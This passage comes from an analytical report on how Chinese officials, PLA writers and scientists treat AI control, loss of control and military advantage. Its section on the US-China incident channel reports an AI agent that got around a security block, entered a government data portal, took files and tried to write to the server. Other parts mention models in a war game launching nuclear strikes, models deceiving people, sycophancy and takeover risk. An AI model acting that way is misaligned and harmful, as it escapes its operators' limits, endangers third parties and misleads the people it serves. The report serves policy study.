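Wu thus connected two claims that the national plans left separate, that a country wins through adoption and that adoption requires trust. This argument makes trust a condition of advantage, though it comes from one engineer at a technical conference, and *anquan* there mostly concerns software flaws and "hallucinations", the false answers that models invent. Still, the argument gives a country no reason to stop, because a pause would also delay the adoption that Wu thinks decides the contest.

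The refusal alone doesn't show which interpretation is right. Donald Trump also brushed off the warnings, to protect the American lead over China, according to another headline in The Straits Times. The two governments therefore gave much the same answer, whatever they believe about control. Rivalry doesn't fully explain China's answer, since a country that is behind should want the country ahead to slow down if it can keep going itself.

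A better test would be a reciprocal offer with inspections on both sides, or a Chinese model that failed a safety test when no foreign government was asking for restraint. If regulators kept that model off the market at a real cost to its developer, their decision would be better evidence of their priorities than their reply to Anthropic. For now, Chen's sentence about the battlefield is more direct evidence than the refusal, and it counts against the idea that he sees control as a condition of power.

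### The talks with Washington

Ten days after the refusal, Beijing agreed to discuss AI risks with the US government. Trump gave a state dinner for Xi in Washington on 24 September. According to China Central Television's report *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) ("A 'turning point' for AI in China and the US?"), the two sides agreed at their summit to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November 2026.

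When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to hold government talks on AI. Progress before then had been slow. The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, after a summit in San Francisco the year before. In Lima in November 2024, their presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Scholars from Tsinghua CISS and Brookings have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and international security since October 2019. In a June 2026 collection from the Tsinghua center, Xiao Qian argued that China and the United States should not overlook AI safety as a subject for cooperation while most attention was on tariffs, trade and chips.

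The terms that China Central Television reported contain no commitment on loss of control. They mention "risks" and "incidents", either of which could include it, but define neither word. Chen and an American safety researcher could both support a dialogue on AI risks while having completely different risks in mind.

The incident channel may be useful sooner. In June an OpenAI agent that was collecting Australian health data hit a security block, got around it and entered a government data portal. It took internal files and tried to write to the server. If an American AI agent did this to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might mistake it for an attack by American intelligence. A quick message saying that nobody had ordered the intrusion could prevent retaliation, if Beijing believed it.

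Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, compared such a channel to the Cold War "red telephone." That was actually a telegraph link, which Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Like that link, an incident channel helps governments manage an emergency that has already begun. It doesn't require either side to test its models for self-copying or to hold back a dangerous one.

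Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society said he understood that the channel was already operating. The same broadcast included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's argument that rivals can cooperate to prevent an AI takeover, which no country wants, as Washington and Moscow did to prevent nuclear war. Chinese state television was willing to air a warning about loss of control within weeks of Beijing's refusal to slow down, at least when it came from a foreign scientist and supported talks that Xi had just approved.

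## Chinese military writing on control of AI in war

PLA writers fairly often argue that unreliable AI will perform badly in combat. This is close to arguing that military advantage depends on control, but they do not claim that a weapon nobody can control adds nothing to an army's strength, and some imply the opposite. In 2020 two writers in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper, assumed that unsafe AI could still help a country seize a strategic advantage. In 2025 two others warned that keeping people in charge of firing would weaken deterrence.

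A weapon that its operators cannot control can be dangerous without causing their defeat. A drone swarm that ignores an order to return might kill civilians or widen a war and still destroy the enemy's radar. Lack of control would lose a battle only if the swarm attacked its own side, wasted its missiles on decoys, came under enemy command, or went unused because soldiers didn't trust it. An argument that control is necessary for military advantage has to show that lack of control can lead to failures like these.

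### The debate from 2020 to 2023

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a CSET study, analyzed 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, defense industry engineers and researchers wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. The other 11 listed other affiliations or none.

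Bresnick's table of worries about AI has two entries under controllability, compared with eight under explainability, which is whether people can tell why a system reached its answer. One entry is a call to restrict the deployment of military AI because of doubts about control. The other is a warning that people may be unable to control AI completely, which could endanger society. Both are arguments about danger, as is the fear, expressed by experts elsewhere in the study, that losing control of an AI system could escalate a conflict.

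Bresnick reports that Chinese experts connect trust to the risk of defeat. They think untrustworthy systems may be less effective in war, because soldiers who doubt a system will use it badly or not at all. The experts also thought that only testing could establish how effective a system would be in combat, and they found China's testing weak. Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, tests are expensive and sometimes unsafe, and China had few standards for them. A drone also has to pass tests first alone and then as part of a swarm.

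Data was another weakness. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military records existed only on paper. Others pointed out that China had not fought a war for more than four decades and that its exercises lacked the intensity of combat. A targeting system trained on data from such exercises might work in later exercises but fail against an enemy who jams its sensors.

Some experts worried that hackers could take over a system. This is the clearest case in which losing control would lose a battle, but control would pass to a human enemy, so the worry is about "controllable" in the network-security sense.

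"Less effective" is a modest claim, because an untrustworthy weapon can be worse than a trustworthy one and still be better than none, particularly for an army that thinks it is behind. Most of these experts thought the United States was ahead, and despite their doubts they favored developing the new weapons as China's best chance of winning a future war.

Bresnick found the articles by searching for AI together with terms such as "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", a method likely to turn up writers who worry about escalation. Bresnick thinks the doubts in these articles resemble the Pentagon's own, but the study doesn't systematically compare them with the views of US experts, so it can't show which side is more cautious.

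Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, examined all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. Of these, 132 dealt with "intelligentization", the PLA's term for making AI central to sensing, command and weapons. Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, found frequent warnings that unmanned weapons could act against their operators' intentions, strike first by mistake or move faster than political leaders could follow. Some writers wanted a "human in the loop", meaning a person who must decide before the system acts.

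Others expected people's role to shrink. They described three phases, in which AI first improves commanders' decisions, then drafts whole operational plans, and finally dominates decisions on the battlefield. One argument was an analogy with the game of Go, where the program AlphaZero, which learned only by playing against itself, beat AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games. Perhaps only an AI will likewise be able to defeat a military AI. If so, an army that insists on human decisions will be at a disadvantage.

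Takagi concluded that the PLA was betting on AI despite knowing its faults because PLA writers expected new forms of war in which many old problems would disappear. They compared this to London in the early 20th century, where 300,000 horses covered the streets in manure until the motor car replaced them. The comparison offers little reassurance about control, since cars also caused accidents.

These studies describe a debate from before most of today's AI systems existed. They also leave open whether PLA writers thought unsafe AI would be useless. Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei came closest to answering this in a May 2020 *PLA Daily* article on managing the risks of intelligentization. They wrote that developers could hardly guarantee that AI systems would be robust and predictable. Countries would still take great risks with them, they argued, because AI would help in seizing strategic advantage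 and no great power dared to fall behind. They called this a "prisoner's dilemma" (囚徒困境).

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by taking the risky option whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither took it. The description only fits if risky AI brings some advantage. If an unreliable system were worthless, a sensible government would let its rival waste money on it. Xu and Yang were warning against the race, but their warning assumes that risky AI brings an advantage, which is the same belief that drives the race.

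Another article in the same issue made a better case that human control helps an army win, though it dealt only with a planning tool. Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang argued that computerized war games had become less useful as programs took over and left people little room to intervene. The most famous successes of war games, such as Japan's rehearsals for Pearl Harbor, came before computers. Hu and Wang wanted computers to handle routine matters such as movement, and people to handle command decisions and damage.

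### "Humans plan and AI executes"

Since then, *PLA Daily* has insisted more and more often that people must stay in command. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, counted 45 articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025 asserting the human commander's final authority over operations that use AI.

Much of this growth reflects the newspaper's increased coverage of AI. Articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share asserting human authority rose only slightly, from just under 5 percent to about 6 percent. Lim identified the articles by keyword, a method that measures how often a phrase appears but not how much weight the writer gave it.

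PLA writers most often defend human command on grounds of responsibility, arguing that only a person can answer for the risks of war. That argument would hold even if machines made better decisions, so it has little to do with whether human command helps win wars.

A *PLA Daily* article of 31 December 2024 favored a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", according to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*. The *PLA Daily* article argued that AI works within preset limits and its responses often lack originality, whereas a commander can adapt and exploit an enemy's weaknesses. It said people should make the final decisions, partly to guard against errors from systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect.

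This argument makes human command a source of military strength, but only while AI remains unoriginal. Some of the writers in Takagi's study already thought that AI could surpass most commanders. If it did, an officer persuaded by the New Year's Eve article would have to reconsider whether human command was still an advantage.

The slogan also allows the machine a lot of autonomy. If a commander orders a swarm to clear an island of air defenses and the swarm chooses each target, a human has planned and an AI has executed, even though nobody approved any particular strike. The article notes, however, that even autonomous missile defenses usually rely on human operators for final decisions.

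PLA writers have come closest to saying that badly behaved AI loses battles in a June 2026 warning about flattery. Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* reports that an article in *PLA Daily* called AI's tendency to agree with its users a "severe threat". AI models learn partly from people's reactions to their answers, and people tend to reward agreement. The article warned that in war this tendency would damage command decisions and make miscalculations, losses and collateral damage more likely.

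Suppose a general is convinced that the enemy will land in the north and asks an AI to assess the plan. A system that tends to agree with its user would collect the evidence for a northern landing and play down the ships gathering in the south. The general would have full authority and could switch the system off at any time, but would still lose the battle. Agreeing too readily with the general is almost the opposite of escaping control, and giving the general the last word does not correct it.

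Other PLA authors have raised similar problems. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study (Wang, Lathrop et al., 2026), reviewed more than 100 articles and news items from January 2024 to July 2025. It found warnings about hallucinations and about "information cocoons", in which officers see only what the AI selects. A March 2025 *PLA Daily* article called in its title for guarding against "AI hallucinations" and holding the initiative in intelligentized war. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argued that the quality of the users determines whether such operations succeed. The navy's newspaper also ran a series to teach navy personnel about intelligent warfare, including an article translated as *The "Cans" and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024).

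The reliability of AI also depends on what officers report. Lim found about 340 *PLA Daily* articles on AI and the quality of its data, including a warning that a model trained on skewed data might fire at secondary targets. None of the articles Lim collected connected bad data to the purge of senior officers. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, chief of its Joint Staff Department. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear has good reason to exaggerate his unit's readiness, and an AI that plans from his reports will overestimate it too. Lim points out that the newspaper could hardly print this, so the lack of such articles doesn't show that officers have missed the problem.

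The purges also raise the question of which human is supposed to be in control. Lim cites a March 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs* by Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who studied thousands of Chinese military procurement requests. They concluded that China's leaders do not fully trust the chain of command and may use AI to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Xi could find a machine that follows the center's instructions easier to control than a general. The newspaper defends the commander's authority mostly in operational language, which by Lim's count outnumbers the language of Party control by more than 20 to one, but Lim cautions that the two overlap in a Party army.

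### The AGI dilemma

On 21 January 2025 *PLA Daily* published "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI" (AGI带来的战争思考), by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University, the PLA's highest academic institution. Hu held the rank of major general and was the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer war-gaming system. The article uses the Chinese term 通用人工智能 once and then the English abbreviation "AGI", which avoids the ambiguity that complicates the dispute over Chinese AGI ambitions.

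Rong and Hu doubt that AGI would prevent wars by making states less likely to misjudge each other's strength. AGI is itself opaque and unpredictable, they argue, so it could replace the old fog of war with a thicker "artificial intelligence fog". Even good predictions might make leaders overconfident. And if AGI favors the attacker, the best defense is to strike first, which makes every crisis more dangerous. They also think armies are likely to deploy immature AGI weapons, because some countries will be behind others in the technology.

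Rong and Hu raise the question of control in their section on deterrence, which means having enough force to frighten an enemy out of acting. They write that an AGI would respond quickly, carry out decisions without hesitation and feel no empathy. Denying it the authority to fire would, in their view, greatly reduce the deterrent effect, but granting that authority would let machines decide whether people live or die.

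They do not explain the first half of the dilemma, but the reasoning can be inferred. An enemy facing a human commander might hope to attack before he can decide, or hope that he will lose his nerve. A machine that is certain to fire at once removes both hopes, but also the commander's chance to notice that the alarm was false. For the second half, they cite a study in which language models playing a war game suddenly launched nuclear attacks, even from a neutral posture. They also cite Geoffrey Hinton's remark that he had never seen a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one.

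Rong and Hu conclude that AI must remain under human control and be "aligned" with human values. They argue that people might misuse it in a moment of passion, that it can never be free of bias because people train it, and that nobody should hand ethical and political decisions to it. This limit is more meaningful than most because they accept it while acknowledging that it means a weaker deterrent. Officials who promise to keep AI controllable seldom mention a drawback.

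They do not claim that an AGI must be under human control to give a military advantage. If they believed that an uncontrolled AGI was useless in war, there would be no dilemma, because a military would lose nothing by withholding the authority to fire. They also do not specify whether "human control" means that a person approves every shot or only sets the rules beforehand. The loss of deterrence would be much smaller in the second case.

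The article ends by telling readers to embrace AGI boldly but cautiously, and to work out how to guard against an adversary using it in a surprise attack. This doesn't show whether the writers would fear a rival's uncontrolled system, since the attacker might have perfect control of its AGI. In an afterword, the editor Ye Chaoyang wrote that nobody can halt technological development, and that those who see its direction clearly will be better placed to seize the initiative.

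Later PLA writing has not visibly taken up the dilemma. In 2025 and 2026 the discussion moved to practical matters, such as using DeepSeek's models, buying equipment and connecting AI to command networks. Wang and colleagues, who reviewed the period from a year before the article appeared to six months after, found little attention to "uncontrolled AI agency" in PLA publications. They suggest that PLA researchers may not be interested, may discuss the subject only in classified journals, or may leave it to civilians.

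Much of the difference between the RAND study and Bresnick's probably comes from the sources they used. The RAND team reviewed mainly technical journals, such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*, where engineers writing about missile guidance have no reason to discuss the end of human control. Bresnick searched for articles on strategic stability. The difference therefore does not show that the PLA became less worried after the period Bresnick studied.

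### Speed and autonomy

Other PLA writers treat human slowness as the problem. An article in PLA Daily (2021) compared how long armies took to complete the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting:

| War | Length of the cycle, according to the article |
|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | About 3 days |
| Kosovo, 1999 | About 3 hours |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 19 minutes |
| Iraq, 2003 | 10 minutes |
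| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Close to real time, for drones that both find and strike targets |

The wars were so different that the figures are only a rough guide. The article concluded that windows of advantage now close almost at once, and that decisions based only on a commander's experience had become "dull and sluggish" (愚钝迟缓). If that is right, an army that requires a person to approve each strike could lose the battle. Control would then reduce military power, as in the first half of Rong and Hu's dilemma.

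Many writers looked for a compromise between autonomy and human control. An article in PLA Daily (2023) argued that unmanned craft had too little autonomy to keep up in a hard fight. It proposed that they hold formation and avoid threats by themselves but carry out orders from crewed craft. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022) found that PLA authors expected officers and AI to share command decisions, each making up for the other's weaknesses.

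The more recent texts that Wang and colleagues quote give AI a larger role. Major General Zeng Haiqing wrote in 2024 that intelligent systems could make "instant kills" possible. On 23 January 2025, two days after the AGI article, *PLA Daily* published a proposal by Gao Kai and Chen Liang, of an air defense brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, for a system that would assign weapons to targets much as a ride-hailing app assigns drivers to passengers. Commanders would no longer choose the weapon in advance. A list of targets would go out in real time, and software would compare the available weapons, estimate the damage each could do, assign the strikes and "autonomously close the kill chain" (自主闭合杀伤链). The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to destroying it.

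In the passage that the RAND team translates, this system assigns the strikes itself and no person approves them, although Gao and Chen call it a decision-support system, which suggests that it only advises. The system could still satisfy "humans plan and AI executes" if a commander had drawn up the list of targets.

Three researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, Pei, Shi and Huo, predicted in 2024 that swarms of unmanned systems would increasingly become the "main actors" in war. In the same article, they warned that autonomous weapons would make a "hegemonic country" more willing to intervene abroad, because fewer things would deter it. They fear that such weapons will work well for the other side, which gives China a reason to build its own.

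In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that researchers at the same university had tested software that lets one operator control more than 200 drones. If each drone found one target in the same minute, the operator would have less than a third of a second to consider each target. At that ratio, a person can set the mission and call it off, but can't judge individual strikes.

It is unclear how much of this the PLA can do. Wang and colleagues reviewed PLA publications and found only conceptual discussion of faster decision cycles and of cooperation between AI agents, with no evidence of working applications. The articles are therefore better evidence of what the PLA hopes for than of how it would fight now.

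The enthusiasm has continued in 2026. In the abstract of a journal article, Sun Bolin, of the Chinese Association of Automation's expert advisory committee, described AI as an important pillar of the military's ability to win wars and did not mention control. In April, a PLA commentary on the Iran war said it was "inevitable" that the PLA would embrace AI and that doing so was necessary to gain the advantage in future wars, according to a *South China Morning Post* summary reported in *China's military mouthpiece said AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point"* (Loosley, 2026).

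### What China has told other governments

On 11 March 2026, a month before that commentary, the defense ministry drew a different lesson from the same war. A reporter asked its spokesman, Jiang Bin, about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of American companies' AI and about its use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. The demand followed a January memo in which the Pentagon had put speed first. Jiang answered that letting algorithms decide who lives and dies erodes ethics and responsibility in war. In its headline, the ministry called for military AI to be "led by humans" and for preventing "loss of control" (由人主导、防止失控).

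The ministry was criticizing the United States in public, while the commentary was advice to Chinese officers on what to learn from it. The two statements are compatible if the PLA means to use AI heavily and keep people in charge. But Jiang's argument was about ethics, and he did not suggest that the American approach would weaken the US military.

China has taken a similar line at the United Nations, where its promises are narrower than they sound. In April 2018 it told UN talks on autonomous weapons that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. The ban would not cover developing them. Its position paper that month gave such weapons five basic characteristics:

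- they are lethal;
- no human intervenes or exercises control while they carry out a task;
- nobody can stop them once they have started;
- they kill regardless of conditions and targets;
- they learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations.

Under a strict reading, a weapon must have all five characteristics to meet the definition. A drone that finds and kills people on its own but has an off switch would fall outside it. Few generals would want a weapon that met the definition, so China would give up very little. The third characteristic suggests that Chinese officials see no acceptable use for a weapon that nobody can stop, but they presented this as a matter of humanitarian law and did not say that such a weapon would fail in battle.

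In a December 2021 paper, China asked all countries to keep weapons under human control and not to use AI to pursue absolute military advantage. In 2022 it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined much as before, and regulating "acceptable" ones, which may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them at any time. These papers are negotiating positions and don't bind China. The suspension requirement is also weaker than requiring people to approve each attack, and a swarm like the one in the January 2026 tests could meet it.

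Civilian scholars in China combine the same two aims. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao argued in 2025 that American military AI could encourage preemptive nuclear strikes and an arms race. They recommended first that China greatly strengthen its own intelligentized forces, and second that it promote global rules for AI weapons.

The most specific commitment came in Lima in November 2024, when Xi and Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. For these weapons, Xi had in effect settled the dilemma that Rong and Hu published two months later. The Party has a further reason to want human control, since it would hardly let its own officers launch a nuclear weapon without orders, let alone a machine.

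The statement commits China only to having a person make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. It is a political promise without inspections or penalties, and Biden left office two months later. It does not cover conventional weapons or keep AI out of the steps that lead to a nuclear decision, such as detecting a launch or recommending a response. An article in Bresnick's study had warned against using poorly understood algorithms in early-warning systems. If such a system falsely reported an attack, a leader with a few minutes to respond would still make the decision, as the statement requires, but would be relying on the false report.

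## Chinese diplomats and scientists on losing control of AI

China's ambassador to the United Nations asked other governments in 2023 to prevent risks "beyond human control". Xi spoke of AI and "loss of control" in Shanghai three years later. Chinese scientists who share this concern mostly describe a danger to humanity, while an analyst at a think tank close to the security services writes more about American monopoly. None of them claims that a country gains no power from an AI it can't control. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang came closest when he used a comparison with brakes to say that speed depends on control.

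### The stop button

On 18 July 2023 the UN Security Council held its first debate on AI, where China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, proposed five principles. Under the second, "safe and controllable" (安全可控), he called safety a bottom line that countries must hold. He wanted them to make sure people can "press the stop button at critical moments" (在关键时刻……摁下停止键). The translation is from *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

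"Controllable" here means human control of the machine, and the demand sets a limit. Zhang also asked leading technology companies not to develop or use risky technology that could do serious harm, which would cover laboratory work as well as finished products. But a stop button, like the circuit breakers in the 2025 safety framework, can't stop a model that is running on other people's machines.

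Zhang feared that AI could become a "runaway wild horse" (脱缰的野马). Xi used a more favorable image in 2026, of a horse that ran both fast and steadily.

Much of the speech was about rivalry. Zhang accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony by forming exclusive clubs and obstructing other countries' progress. The phrase in the UN's Chinese record, 个别发达国家, could equally mean several countries, so the English is more clearly a reference to the United States. Near the end, he promised to "prioritize development" (坚持发展优先) before promising to maintain common security.

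Still, Zhang was more specific about stopping a dangerous AI than DeLaurentis, the American representative at the same meeting. DeLaurentis spoke about disinformation, bias, cyberattacks and human rights, and wanted military AI to be accountable to a human chain of command, but he did not mention the possibility of AI escaping control.

### Brakes and the accelerator

Ding, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top decision-making body, spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. In answer to a question afterwards, he compared developing AI to driving on an expressway. English versions of the key sentence differ slightly:

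- In the official summary, the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), a driver unsure of the brake "would not feel safe to step on the gas pedal".
- Cao (2025), in *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance*, has Ding saying that without control of the brakes "we can't confidently press the accelerator".
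- Geopolitechs has nearly the same words as Cao. It calls its text a transcript, but the text slips into the third person ("He stressed"), so it is probably a summary too.

All three translations keep the "if", so a translator probably didn't add the condition. Ding made using the accelerator depend on having reliable brakes, rather than just saying that a car needs both, since a driver who trusts the brakes can go faster. On this view, control helps development, so a government that wants to develop AI quickly would have reason to invest in control.

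That still doesn't make control a condition of advantage. A driver with bad brakes can press the accelerator anyway, and on a clear road will arrive first. Ding described what a sensible driver would dare to do and did not mention reckless ones. To conclude that China needn't fear a rival's uncontrolled AI, he would have had to add that reckless drivers crash before they arrive.

He added that China had "robust" regulatory systems and was confident it could manage AI well. The comparison can justify haste as easily as caution, because a driver whose brakes work is free to speed up. Seven months later, the State Council set its target of 90 percent adoption.

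Ding also said that China was developing AI mainly to help its economy and improve its people's lives, and would not "engage in excessive international competition". He warned that disorderly competition among countries would become a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. In the consulate's summary, countries might "descend into" such competition. In MIRI's July 2026 memo, which cites a video of the event, he instead warns against allowing "reckless competition" to "continue", which implies that it has already begun.

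### A danger to humanity

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences briefed the same Security Council meeting as Zhang, giving what he called his personal view. He argued that even today's AI, without being clever, could cause human extinction by exploiting human weaknesses, and that people have found no protection against this (UN Security Council, *Maintenance of international peace and security*, 2023). He also argued that nobody should trust present systems with decisions, because they process information without understanding it and would not even know what "humans" or "death" meant.

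Zeng sees a different problem with superintelligence, which would surpass people in every respect. It might understand people well, but nobody has found a practical reason for it to protect them, and finding one could take decades.

Zeng developed this in an interview with a *People's Daily* commentator, excerpted in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). He expects today's method of training models on people's reactions to fail with a superintelligence, which would have many thoughts people could not follow. He wants AI to develop moral intuition and empathy of its own. This is hard to reconcile with the demand for a stop button, because people would be relying more on the AI's goodness than on their control over it, and an AI with its own conscience might refuse an order.

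In the same interview, Zeng said it was better to "slow down a bit" than to risk an irreversible disaster, and he opposed an arms race. He thought one country might build the first superintelligence without international help, but that making it safe for everyone would require global cooperation. He did not discuss what the country that built it might gain.

Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor. At the 2024 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, he compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than people and said that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". He said the cause could be the machines themselves or malicious people using them. In June 2025 he said that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people.

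Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, treats the danger as a problem of cooperation. He co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control" over autonomous systems. He also led the drafting of a Chinese paper that describes AI safety as a global public good, one that benefits everyone, including those who don't contribute to it. Each country is therefore tempted to leave the work to others, which is a reason to agree on common rules.

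Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), sees existential risk as a reason for China and the United States to rebuild trust. Xiao's chapter in a March 2026 Chinese-language collection from the center is about terrorists and criminals misusing frontier AI, which can happen even when the AI follows its user's instructions perfectly.

The military lawyer Li Qiang wrote the center's glossary entry on loss of control, which Xiao also reviewed. In it, Tsinghua CISS proposes that control is lost when the AI fails to pursue the aims people intended or when people can't effectively supervise it and intervene. Li Qiang borrows two tests from international law for whether a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" requires the state to organize, coordinate or plan the group's operations as well as support it. "Effective control" requires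 direct orders for the particular act. A commander might have overall control of a drone swarm that chooses its own targets, but wouldn't have effective control of it.

All four scholars mainly describe loss of control as a danger to humanity. This affects rivalry differently from the idea that a country must control AI to gain an advantage from it. If an uncontrolled AI might kill everyone, China would have to care what American laboratories were doing, and staying out of the race would not protect it. Someone who believes this has a strong reason to want an agreement, but a government that trusted only its own engineers could instead try to build the system first.

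### China's security and position

In June 2026, Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) wrote about control over access to AI. Anthropic had given its hacking-capable model Mythos only to selected users, including the American and British governments. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026) called this an "exclusive AI club" that gave the technology's leaders a near-monopoly on digital sovereignty.

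Li concluded that China needs "independent and controllable" technology, as a matter of "fundamental national interests", and warned that its security would be in grave danger if other countries cut it off from advanced models, computing power and technical standards. Li feared losing control to the United States, so "controllable" has its supply-chain sense here. Li also complained that AI was developing faster than governments could regulate it, but the article does not describe an AI escaping its operators.

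Li also thought that a Chinese model of governance balancing development with security would help the country "seize the initiative in institutional competition". This links regulation to national standing through prestige and influence over other countries' rules. Li does not argue in the article that an AI system's power depends on whether people can stop it.

Scholars who warn about risks to humanity also think about national power. Xue's institute at Tsinghua and the technology company Alibaba wrote a Chinese draft for comment, *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* ("Global AI governance and China's approach"). They wrote that AI might change the balance of power between states (改变国家间力量对比) and that the United States led in both the technology and its industrial use. In the next sentence they mentioned the ethical and security challenges humanity faces together, but they did not say that a state must meet those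 challenges before AI makes it stronger.

### Is the danger remote?

Few prominent Chinese scientists argue in public that AI could never escape control. Skeptics more often say the risk is distant or a low priority. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has consistently expected AGI around 2045, according to Logogram. In 2015 he hoped that a machine "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than people and that humanity might merge with it, though he acknowledged that it could turn out to be a devil.

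Huang takes even a distant danger seriously. He signed the 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause large AI experiments for six months. He later argued for building stronger shields instead of blunting the spear. On that view, development can continue at full speed as long as defenses keep up, but he has doubted that society will invest as much in defense as in development.

He also co-wrote *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which identifies three sources of danger: models that people can't interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an uncontrollable machine consciousness. The paper appeared in a journal series on AI safety and "independent and controllable" (自主可控) development. The same issue therefore used "controllable" to mean free from dependence on foreign suppliers and "uncontrollable" to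 describe a machine with a will of its own.

Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, thinks loss of control has already happened. In 2022 he said that scientists had expected to lose control of machines only when the machines approached human intelligence, but had lost it while they were still rudimentary. He was referring to neural networks whose behavior nobody can fully explain or direct. Logogram notes that he is chief scientist at a company that sells AI security products, which gives him a reason to stress such problems.

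Zhang Bo has also argued that machines need some freedom and initiative to become intelligent, so people can't make them obey completely. This counts against treating control as a condition of power. If he is right, control beyond a certain point makes AI less capable and puts a country that insists on it at a disadvantage.

Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance equally. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", after the 45-degree line on a graph where the two are equal. It is a stricter version of the official balance between development and security, but it lacks a unit of measurement. Nobody knows how much safety research offsets a doubling of a model's hacking skill, so a laboratory could place itself almost anywhere on the graph.

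### How close they are to policy

Several of these people helped build the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the fullest account of the association and draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and Party documents.

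The scientists have access to the leadership. Xi has sent Yao a public letter of praise. Xue advises the State Council and chaired the committee behind the 2021 ethical norms. Zeng sits on a national committee that helps shape AI governance. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, leads the Tsinghua center where Xiao works. She announced the association in Paris in February 2025 and said the government supported it.

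CnAISDA is weaker than its members. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing and Shanghai laboratories and research institutes under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues found no separate staff or budget, while Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and has more than 100 employees. Unlike the British and American institutes, CnAISDA does not test models itself, although some of its members do. Its main job is to represent China abroad and advise the government, and it is unclear which ministry backs it.

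Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions, and that its experts' fear of catastrophe is a minority view in Chinese AI policy. They also think Xi's April 2025 remarks on monitoring and early warning may show the group's influence. These views are compatible, since a government may back a group for diplomatic reasons and then listen to its experts.

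Fu's argument for open models shows how concern for humanity can coincide with national interest. The Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio has warned that releasing powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. Fu replied that open models may be easier to misuse but that their transparency helps people find problems. The argument has some merit, and it also protects open models, a field in which Chinese companies lead.

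### Is the talk meant for foreigners?

At a congressional hearing in June 2025, the American defense analyst Thomas Mahnken said he suspected that China had no "parallel conversation" about AI's risks. If he were right, Chinese warnings would be meant for foreign audiences, perhaps to persuade Americans to slow down. One way to check is to compare what the same people and institutions say at home and abroad.

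| Speaker or body | To foreign audiences | At home |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | A stop button (Zhang Jun, 2023) | People's right to terminate an AI at any time (ethical norms, 2021) |
| Zeng Yi | Risk of extinction (2023) | Better to slow down (*People's Daily* interview, 2026) |
| Xue Lan | Irreversible loss of control (2024) | Human control in the 2021 norms, and the balance of power in his institute's draft |
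| Li Yan | American monopoly (June 2026) | Possible loss of control of general AI, among other risks (October 2026) |

The strong form of the charge is wrong. The government called in Chinese for an AI off switch two years before Zhang did so in New York. Li's case is the opposite of the charge, because the article for foreign readers left out the danger and the later Chinese one included it. Logogram adds that most of its sources for Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo are in Chinese, and that many are speeches given to entirely Chinese audiences and never promoted abroad.

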